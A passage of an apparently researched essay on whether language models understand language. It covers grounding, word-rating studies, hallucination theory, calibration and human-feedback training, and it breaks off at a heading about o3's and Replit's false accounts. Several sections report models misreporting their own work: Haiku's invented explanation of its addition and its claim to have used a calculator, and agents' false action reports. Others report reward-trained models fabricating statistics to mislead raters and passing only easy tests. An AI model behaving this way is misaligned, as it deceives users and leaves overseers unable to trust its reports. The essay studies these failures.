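The result is strong evidence of functional competence, the ability to use language rather than just to form it correctly. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years, so the model could not have recalled a published one, and luck cannot explain 17 million lines of valid argument. Alpöge and Claude produced the result together, and checking the proof does not show who contributed what. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

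In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares the approach to Deep Blue, the computer that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. Zador says he is not a mathematician, and he produced his map of the proof automatically. Even if the comparison is right, a program that searches extensively could still understand, in the sense of being able to use concepts in new cases. There are far too many possible arguments to try them all, so a successful search must somehow favour promising ones. Searle would presumably not accept this as evidence of understanding, since he held that no result can show that a program understands.

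Mancoridis and colleagues' argument limits what we can infer from the proof. If a person had proved the Riemann hypothesis on their own, we would assume they could also explain the proof, teach a class on prime numbers and notice a mistake in a student's homework. For a model, each of these abilities needs its own test. Williams raises the possibility that models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics also has little to do with sticks, bears or museum opening hours, so success in it is weak evidence of how well a model keeps track of facts about the world.

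Others object that the proof gives people too little understanding. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) reports a widespread view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for their real goal, human understanding, and that they lose value as a proxy if machines can produce them without it. De Toffoli and Duede go further and want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and learn from. This is a reasonable complaint about what mathematicians have gained so far, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem or show that Claude lacked understanding. The Riemann proof applies concepts successfully but hardly explains anything to its readers, the reverse of the Potemkin study, in which models could explain concepts that they failed to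 apply.

A Lean proof also doesn't support claims in a paper's English text that go beyond what the proof covers. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of the 290 papers with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

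## Bodies and senses: comparing human and model ratings of words

Othello and number theory don't require a sense of smell, but people learn a lot about roses by smelling and touching them. Psychologists have asked thousands of people to express this kind of knowledge as numerical ratings of words, and researchers can ask language models the same questions.

### The rating task

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares models' ratings of words with two large collections of human ratings, which psychologists call norms. In one collection, the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words. Xu and colleagues used seven of its scales: valence (how good or bad something is), arousal (how exciting or calming), dominance (how much in control it makes you feel), size, gender association, concreteness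 and imageability (how easy it is to picture).

For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated nearly 40,000 words for how strongly they experience each concept through their senses and actions. Six sensory scales cover sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception (the sense of what is happening inside the body). Five motor scales cover actions with the hands and arms, the feet and legs, the mouth and throat, the rest of the head, and the torso. The two collections share 4,442 words.

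The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro from Google, nearly the same instructions as the human raters. When the researchers asked ChatGPT how much it experienced a word through sensing or moving, it kept answering that it had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience the word that way. The task measures a model's knowledge of human experience, so even a perfect score would not show that the model has experiences of its own.

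### Results for GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Xu and colleagues first checked whether models and people ranked the words in the same order on each scale. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-4 scored 0.93 for valence and concreteness, 0.91 for imageability, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hands and arms. It scored only 0.64 for arousal, so the Glasgow scales were not always easier than the bodily ones.

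People also disagree with each other, so the researchers compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between pairs of people. On the Glasgow scales, 16 of the 28 comparisons (seven scales and four models) gave no sign that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions, and all six involved GPT-4. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping for GPT-4, which did about as well as another person on four of the six senses.

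The third comparison looked at how the words are arranged relative to one another. "Pasta" and "roses" both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count too. If *u* and *v* are the lists of ratings for two words, the distance between the words is

*d*(*u*, *v*) = √[(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *v*<sub>1</sub>)² + (*u*<sub>2</sub> − *v*<sub>2</sub>)² + …]

The researchers calculated this distance for every pair of words, once from a person's ratings and once from a model's, and correlated the two sets. The table shows the average result for each company's two models.

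| Models | Glasgow scales | Senses | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4) | about 0.41 | about 0.39 | about 0.19 |
| Google (PaLM 2, Gemini) | about 0.31 | about 0.08 | about 0.09 |

The decline from general features to sensory and then motor ones is less regular than the gradual one Xu and colleagues describe. OpenAI's models lost almost nothing on the sensory features, while Google's lost nearly everything there.

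Agreement may have been lowest for actions because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Disagreement among the human raters may also explain part of the drop. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, collected similar ratings and found that an individual rater's answers correlated with the group's average at about 0.64 for the senses but only about 0.47 for actions. The more people disagree, the less closely a model can match them individually. Disagreement can't be the whole explanation, though, because actions also did worst in the comparison that allowed for it.

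Trott and Bergen also point out that a rating for "table" could describe a wooden table or a table of data. When people rate an ambiguous word on its own, they seem to rate its more common meaning, which is usually the more concrete one. Trott and Bergen therefore had people rate 112 such words in four sentences each, and GPT-4's ratings of the words in those sentences agreed reasonably well with the human ratings.

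### Whether images helped

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained only on text. If images helped, the newer models should have improved most on features connected with sight, and they did. In the human ratings, imageability correlates strongly with how visual a word is, while taste does not. How strongly a feature correlated with visual ratings accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM 2.

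GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, however, and OpenAI has not published the details of its training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed comparably to GPT-4 on the ratings. DeepSeek-V3 works only with text, so images may be only one way to get this knowledge. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) suggest repeating the comparison with models of hearing and smell, and ask how much sensory information language already contains.

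### Newer models

The models that Xu and colleagues tested are about three years old. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one task, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, taste and smell, movement, emotion and time. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, not far below the estimated 0.87 between two groups of people. Larger models did better. The two small Gemma models that the researchers examined most closely were still weakest on the sensory scales.

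The models did much worse when nobody told them what to rate. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns and asked them to list four properties or situations that each one brought to mind. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and verbal association. They then checked whether, for example, the words that led people to mention feelings also led the models to do so.

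No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.38, and GPT-5.4's was 0.30. The estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. Models mentioned feelings less often than people did and relied more on verbal associations. They resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably better. The human data came from a German study and the models worked from English translations, which might have lowered the scores, but a second experiment with different words and categories gave almost the same result.

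A model can give an unusual list and still understand the word, since somebody who answers "law" and "court" for "justice" presumably knows what justice is. Base models came moderately closer to people, so post-training may also have taught the models to answer like a reference book. But on the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human level when rating and 32% when listing. What a model can report about feelings and sensations when asked may therefore have little influence on what it writes unprompted. The Potemkin study found a similar gap between defining a concept and using it.

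### Training a model on people's ratings

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human sensory and motor ratings. They compared the model's distances between words with those in the human data, much as Xu and colleagues had done. On English test words, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the correlation for English words, to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the correlation for actions rose too, from about 0.11 to 0.35.

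The training supplied only people's numerical ratings of words such as "rose" and "football", so it did not ground the model in the world as a camera or a robot arm might. But the model can't simply have memorised the ratings, because it also improved in another language and on scales it had not been trained on. It probably already had much of the relevant information from text and learned how to express it on a scale from 0 to 5.

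Before the training, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how visual things are had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, although the model accepts images. It seems more likely that it used the scale differently from people than that it knew nothing about what can be seen. A low correlation with human ratings is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it appears.

Other evidence suggests mere imitation. When Wu and colleagues presented human judgments as questions and answers instead, the trained model was no better than the original at rating 5 of the 11 features. If training had given the model a fuller grasp of the words, more of the benefit should have carried over. A better test would be whether training on ratings also improves a model's advice about physical tasks, such as carrying a mattress downstairs.

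### What blind people know about sight

People who have been blind from birth also learn about colour and light largely from what others tell them. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind and sighted adults give almost identical judgments of how similar words like "sparkle" and "glimpse" are. Blind children use "look" and "see" appropriately. Blind adults don't seem to treat visual words as merely abstract, since their brains respond differently to "rainbow" and "freedom". Their response to "rainbow" also differs from their response to "rain", which they can feel and hear.

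Language conveys some facts about colour better than others. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of manufactured objects whose colour has no function. This would be expected if people learn colours partly through explanation, because there is a reason for a stop sign to be red but usually none for a mug to be blue.

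Blind people may also make more use of patterns in language than sighted people do. In *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, blind and sighted participants decided whether strings of letters or sounds were real words. When a word had many close neighbours in meaning, as measured from patterns in text, responses sped up more for blind participants than for sighted ones.

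Language models can pick up similar knowledge. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites earlier work which found that text-trained models arrange colour words internally in a way that matches how people see the colours. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* reports that GPT-4 sorted the same numerical colour codes differently in Russian and in English, which suggests that the language of the question affects its answers about colour.

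The comparison with blindness is limited because a blind person can still touch a banana, feel the sun and walk to the stop sign, and can connect what they hear about colour to these experiences. It shows that language can make up for one missing sense, but not that it can make up for all of them at once.

### Four views of what a body is for

Psychologists who defend grounded cognition hold that understanding a word involves partly re-enacting the experiences behind it. Reading about kicking, for example, activates brain areas that control movement. But *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* explains that this activity might be necessary for understanding, helpful but not necessary, or a side effect. People who have never seen anything understand "sparkle" well, which is evidence against the view that re-enacting experiences is necessary, at least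 for sight.

Deb Roy, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built his early career on the idea that understanding words requires a physical body and life experience. He tells Dizikes (2026), in *Q&A*, that ChatGPT prompted him to return to the philosophical literature on the question.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence requires contact with something outside the symbols, which need not be physical. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise think that a system's words can refer to things even if it has no body. Ma and Narayanan define intelligence as having four abilities: pursuing goals, predicting, understanding causes and learning from experience. They think prediction needs no grounding, but the other three do, because an agent has to tell better situations from worse ones and see what its actions change.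 Files and websites, they say, can provide this grounding. They imagine an agent on a server that has to earn a set amount of money. It sells code fixes, writes its own tools and compares what each method brings in, while a human helper only follows its instructions.

None of the four abilities mentions a body, so the definition already contains much of the conclusion. Ma and Narayanan allow that a body may be necessary for physical intuition, but reply that intelligence doesn't require such intuition. This leaves open words for actions, where Xu and colleagues found the most trouble. The argument is more convincing for words like "file" and "delete". An agent that deletes a file, tries to open it and gets an error has dealt directly with what those words refer to.

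In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) argue that language is something living people do together, with gestures, pauses and tone as well as words, and not a thing that data could capture. They say it requires a body, participation and what they call precariousness, meaning that a living body falls apart unless it keeps acting. Things therefore matter to it, and conversations have stakes too, as in a job interview. They compare a chatbot to a video game that generates new landscape wherever the player walks but shows only a blur when the player goes up to a rock.

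This comparison explains well how a model can always say more, but invented details are often precise. For example, ChatGPT gave Amanda Guinzburg specific but invented quotations from essays it had not retrieved. Birhane and McGann go too far when they also call all of a model's output fabrication, even when it is accurate, on the grounds that the same process produces true and false sentences. That process can depend on evidence in some cases and not others, as when the attention heads carried "book" from a description of a scene to the next spoken word.

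In the *Atlantic* essay *Words Without Consequence*, Roy (2026) turns from bodies to accountability. People who speak carelessly risk their reputations, and sometimes fines or lawsuits. In a passage quoted by MIT News, he says these pressures depend on "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse by what they say", which a language model is not.

Roy's argument is better at explaining why people can rely on each other's words than at explaining what the words mean, since someone with nothing to lose can still tell a meaningful lie. But it bears directly on whether confident prose counts as evidence. A surgeon who could lose her licence has a strong reason to check the scan before saying which kidney to remove, so her confidence is some evidence that she has checked. Developers penalise a model's false answers during training, but only the ones their graders catch. Roy now wants a person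 to be answerable for every text in public life, whether or not AI helped to write it.

### What robots and image-trained models would have to show

A fair test of whether images help would compare two models with the same size, text and post-training, only one of which had also trained on pictures. If pictures add something that text lacks, the model trained on them should match human ratings of visual features more closely than the other model does, with a much smaller gain on features such as loudness. Ratings alone would not be enough, since training on other people's ratings can also improve the match. Researchers should also ask both models questions whose answers people rarely write down, such as which way an oddly shaped jug will tip when lifted by the handle.

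Research on robots has so far produced suggestive correlations. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) measures whether episodes that look alike to a robot's model also involve similar movements. Models for which this is more often true tend to succeed at more tasks, and the measure correlates more strongly with success than scores on questions about pictures do. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) found that models trained to carry out commands organise what they learn in partly the same way as text and image models. This suggests that text already captures some of the structure of action, but neither result shows whether having a body improves a model's grasp of words.

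Researchers could test this by training three copies of one model: the first through a robot, the second through tasks on a computer, and the third on written descriptions of what the robot did. If only the first got better at new physical problems, that would support the view that some meanings need a body. If the second did equally well, Ma and Narayanan would have a stronger case than they now claim. If the third did too, even acting on an environment would seem unnecessary for this kind of knowledge.

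Such an experiment would not persuade everyone. Searle thought that a camera only gives a program more symbols to match. Birhane and McGann would ask whether the robot had anything at stake in the conversation, and Roy would ask whether it would be any worse off for saying something false. For example, a robot that knew exactly how heavy a box feels could still report that it had moved one it never touched.

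## Fabricated answers: why they sound certain and why readers believe them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give the date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, along with a university and a year, and every title and year was wrong.

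### Why training on true sentences still produces errors

Kalai and colleagues explain fabricated answers by comparing writing true statements with recognising them. Writing them is harder, because a model that writes only true statements must in effect have told them apart from all the false ones it could have written. We should therefore expect a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones to write some false ones.

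To make this exact, they divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and the other half are random picks from *E*. A base model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. If the probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, the model's verdict counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". Let err be the probability that the model writes an error, and err<sub>test</sub> the share of test items it gets wrong. Then

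err ≥ 2 × err<sub>test</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here δ is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the cut-off and how often the training text contains them. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better just by scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down.

The proof covers the two mistakes the model can make on the test. If the model accepts an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true statement, the training text contains a statement to which the model gives a very low probability. Since δ is small, the model must write improbable statements about as often as the training text contains them. But there are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so nearly all the improbable statements it writes will be false.

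The model makes fewer mistakes on the test when the facts follow a pattern. Spelling follows patterns, and models rarely misspell words. Birthdays don't follow from names, so a model can learn them only from text that states them. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often in the training text. To estimate how many birthdays the training text leaves out, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once. The chance that her next bird will belong to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

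The exact bound is the proportion of facts seen once, minus δ and two corrections. One correction is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples, which is nearly 12 percentage points for a million examples and about half a point for a billion. The bound therefore guarantees little for small collections of facts.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that fabricated answers are inevitable only for base models, because pretraining keeps their δ small. A program that looked up some answers in a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate an answer. But it would have a large δ and be very bad at predicting ordinary text.

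The proof doesn't depend on whether words refer to things. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that the original version of this framework has no notion of truth. In that version, a "fact" is a statement that documents of the relevant kind might contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it writes something absent from Wikipedia. Such a hallucination is a failure of grounding in evidence, and the theory doesn't support the claim by Floridi and his colleagues that models hallucinate because they lack grounding in the world.

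Other errors have nothing to do with missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes its letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

The theory explains why base models write false statements, but not why those statements sound certain. One likely reason is that people who write down a birthday usually know it, so obituaries and encyclopedias give the date without hedging. A model that has learned to write such sentences will write them the same way even when it hasn't learned the date. If so, its invented birthdays should sound as certain as its true ones.

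### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think the field's benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark every answer right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth may give partial credit for it, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains fabrications.

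Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, the expected score for answering is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Saying "I don't know" scores 0, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average. Even a randomly guessed birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. A developer who chooses between models by these scores will prefer one that always guesses to an otherwise identical one that sometimes says "I don't know".

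Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*, and that a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* shows that this is above zero exactly when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only if its probability of being right is above the threshold.

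| Chance of being right | No penalty | *t* = 0.5 (penalty 1) | *t* = 0.75 (penalty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The paper itself gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as two points, but its formula gives three.

This argument shows what the usual scoring rewards, but not how much fabrication that scoring causes, since developers also train models to decline questions they can't answer.

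### Familiar names and invented explanations

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how this training works inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the network out of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features affected one another. They then tested their conclusions by strengthening or weakening features in the real model.

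When the researchers used Haiku as a plain text predictor and gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". In its role as the Assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever the Assistant replies to someone. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

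Strengthening the "known answer" features made the model name an apparently random sport for Batkin, such as chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of the sport.

This mechanism can go wrong when the model recognises a name but lacks the information requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku named a famous paper in the field that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it replied that it couldn't name one with confidence. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

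If this is typical, the riskiest questions are about subjects the model has only partly learned. A completely obscure name leaves the default refusal in place, whereas a famous one can switch it off even if the training text contained little about the particular point. But the evidence comes from a few prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Activating the features for unfamiliar names also did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, so they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

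They also asked the model to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Inside the network, one path had estimated the sum at roughly 92, while another had used the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5. Combining the two gives 95 without carrying the 1.

The explanation correctly describes how schools teach addition, but the model used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in separate ways. Training adjusted its parameters until it got sums right, while its explanations imitate ones people have written. So even when the answer is correct and the explanation is clear and valid, the explanation is poor evidence of how the model reached the answer. In another example, the model said it had used a calculator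 to find a cosine, although it had no calculator. Agents sometimes make similar false reports about their actions.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

A model's internal states may contain information about whether its answer is right, but readers benefit only if that information reaches the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's estimates of how likely those answers were to be right. They used answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions and from GPT-4o mini to trivia questions. They calculated internal confidence from the probabilities the models gave to tokens. Participants saw only the question and the model's answer and explanation.

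The researchers used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants' estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained much more information about which answers were right than readers could get from the explanations.

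Participants also trusted the answers too much, particularly on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to better performance would expect more. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUC, though, which depends only on whether participants trusted right answers more than wrong ones.

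In a second experiment, models wrote explanations of different lengths that began with the model saying it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Readers adjusted their estimates in response to these phrases. They also trusted longer explanations more, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and said how sure it was. Since a model can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one, the extra length should have had little effect on readers' trust.

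The gap narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues considered only cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for the least probable answers. Readers were then better at judging whether the answers were correct, but their own final choices on the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell someone without the relevant expertise what the right answer is. Steyvers says in a UC Irvine announcement (2025) that developers could train models to give explanations that let users gauge uncertainty. Training on human preferences may currently have the opposite effect.

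### How raters' preferences enter training

Developers use human ratings as rewards in post-training. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what these ratings measure. They found that refusing to answer lowered an overall rating more than any other fault, while factual errors counted for much less. Like the benchmarks, human ratings therefore reward a plausible guess more than "I don't know".

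Hosking and colleagues also varied the models' tone with hidden instructions to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. One group of raters looked for errors, and the researchers checked a sample of the answers more carefully. Raters missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, partly because those were shorter and made fewer claims.

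Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but good answers may also strike people as more assertive, so this doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues also report that Llama 2 sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They offer this as preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive, though Llama 2 differed from those models in other ways too.

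*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of training more directly by comparing the same models before and after it. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The researchers rewarded it using an automatic imitation of human ratings. Another model wrote short programs. They rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of its program, because people checking programs also tended to use a few easy tests. New raters then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

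Training the models raised raters' approval of their work but barely improved its accuracy. Raters accepted 41.0% of wrong answers about the passages before training and 65.1% afterwards. For wrong programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. After training, raters misjudged answers about the passages 58.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Their overall approval of these answers rose by only 6 percentage points, much less than their approval of wrong ones, so they had not simply become more generous to everything the model wrote.

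The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers, and its invented evidence was more convincing. To support one wrong answer, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a rater commented that they showed the answer was right. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less. The problem therefore came from rewarding answers that convinced hurried raters, not from reinforcement learning itself.

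These were small models, and three minutes is very little time to check a claim against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. More recently, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four related families of small open models. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' average probability for their chosen answers and their accuracy was 9.3 percentage points wider after preference training than before it, with the probability exceeding the accuracy. So this training appears to affect a model's internal probabilities as well as the way it writes.

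### Does confidence fall when accuracy falls?

If models sound most authoritative where their claims are least supported, their confidence should be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. If their tone barely changes, their confidence should be about the same for both. A well-calibrated model would be less confident when wrong, and 80% of the answers it gives with a stated confidence of 80% would be right.

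Researchers can gauge a model's confidence from its internal probabilities, a number it states when asked, or the tone of its ordinary prose. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared the first two. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Kumaran later showed them their answers again and had them choose whether to give each one to a user or say "I don't know".

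Probabilities calculated from the tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.80, while the confidence the models stated as a number had an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.68. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer, and Kumaran thinks it is mainly a sign of that willingness. In the most extreme case, Google's Gemma 4 gave its confidence as 100 for more than 98% of its answers on a test where all four models got fewer than half the questions right. Because its stated confidence hardly ever changed, it couldn't help readers decide which answers to believe.

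Some stronger models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. It scored the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and guessing every answer at random while always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than the guessing baseline. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was also one of the newest.

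Nobody could answer fifty of the questions without direct access to the facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models usually stated about 25% confidence in their answers to these questions, and were right more often than that. So they were least confident where they had the least evidence, the opposite of what critics claim. But the models had been asked for a probability, which encouraged them to say they were guessing in a way that an ordinary question doesn't.

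*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) studied agents that search for answers. In the highest confidence band, an OpenAI model's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but its answers were right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

A model can also be badly calibrated and still informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry and analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They then had it attempt them. After they removed problems that turned out to be unclear or already solved, 87 remained.

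| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Settled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The model's forecasts gave it an average 62% chance of success, which implies settling more than fifty of the 87 conjectures, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Conjectures with higher forecasts were still more likely to be settled, with an AUC of 0.71. Three of the nine settled conjectures had a forecast of 80% or more, compared with six of the 78 unsettled ones, so forecasts that high were about 4.3 times as common among the settled conjectures. Someone who knew the model's overall success rate could use the forecasts to choose problems, but anyone who took a forecast of 80% or more literally would be misled about two times in three. Some of the nine solutions used similar methods,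 so these figures rest on fewer than nine independent successes. Settling nine open conjectures is still a remarkable result.

On some tasks, a model's stated confidence is also unrelated to whether it is right, or even higher when it is wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), this was true of five of the six models asked to judge a writer's age from a text. Several of the models treated writing style as a sign of age. A misleading clue like this can both cause a mistake and raise the model's confidence in it, much as Karpathy's familiar name apparently did.

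Models are therefore most confident where they have the least support on some tasks, but not as a general rule. More often, their confidence falls along with accuracy, but by much too little, and in some models it hardly changes. In most of these measurements, researchers asked the models to give their confidence as a number. For ordinary prose, the best evidence is still the study by Steyvers and colleagues, whose readers did slightly better than guessing. That result better fits the view that tone barely changes with accuracy, though readers may have missed clues in the text or relied on their own knowledge.

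### Models that decline to answer

Some models now decline to answer more often when they are likely to be wrong. All four models in Kumaran's main experiment withheld a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, by about 3 to 22 percentage points. This is useful, but a model can also decline often without reliably identifying which questions it would get wrong.

Moon tested the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues had proposed on 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models decline more often, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, because they were responding to the option to abstain and ignoring the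 threshold.

The models might have ignored the threshold because they couldn't estimate their chances of being right. To check this, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

Larger models appear to respond more to the rule. Moon describes a later study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models declined more questions as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time.

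## Two false accounts from 2025: OpenAI's o3 and Replit's coding agent

A reader can catch an invented birthday by looking up the right date. Language models also make false statements about their own work, such as which programs they ran or which files they opened, and these are much harder to check. Two cases from 2025 drew attention to the problem.

### The prime number that o3 lost

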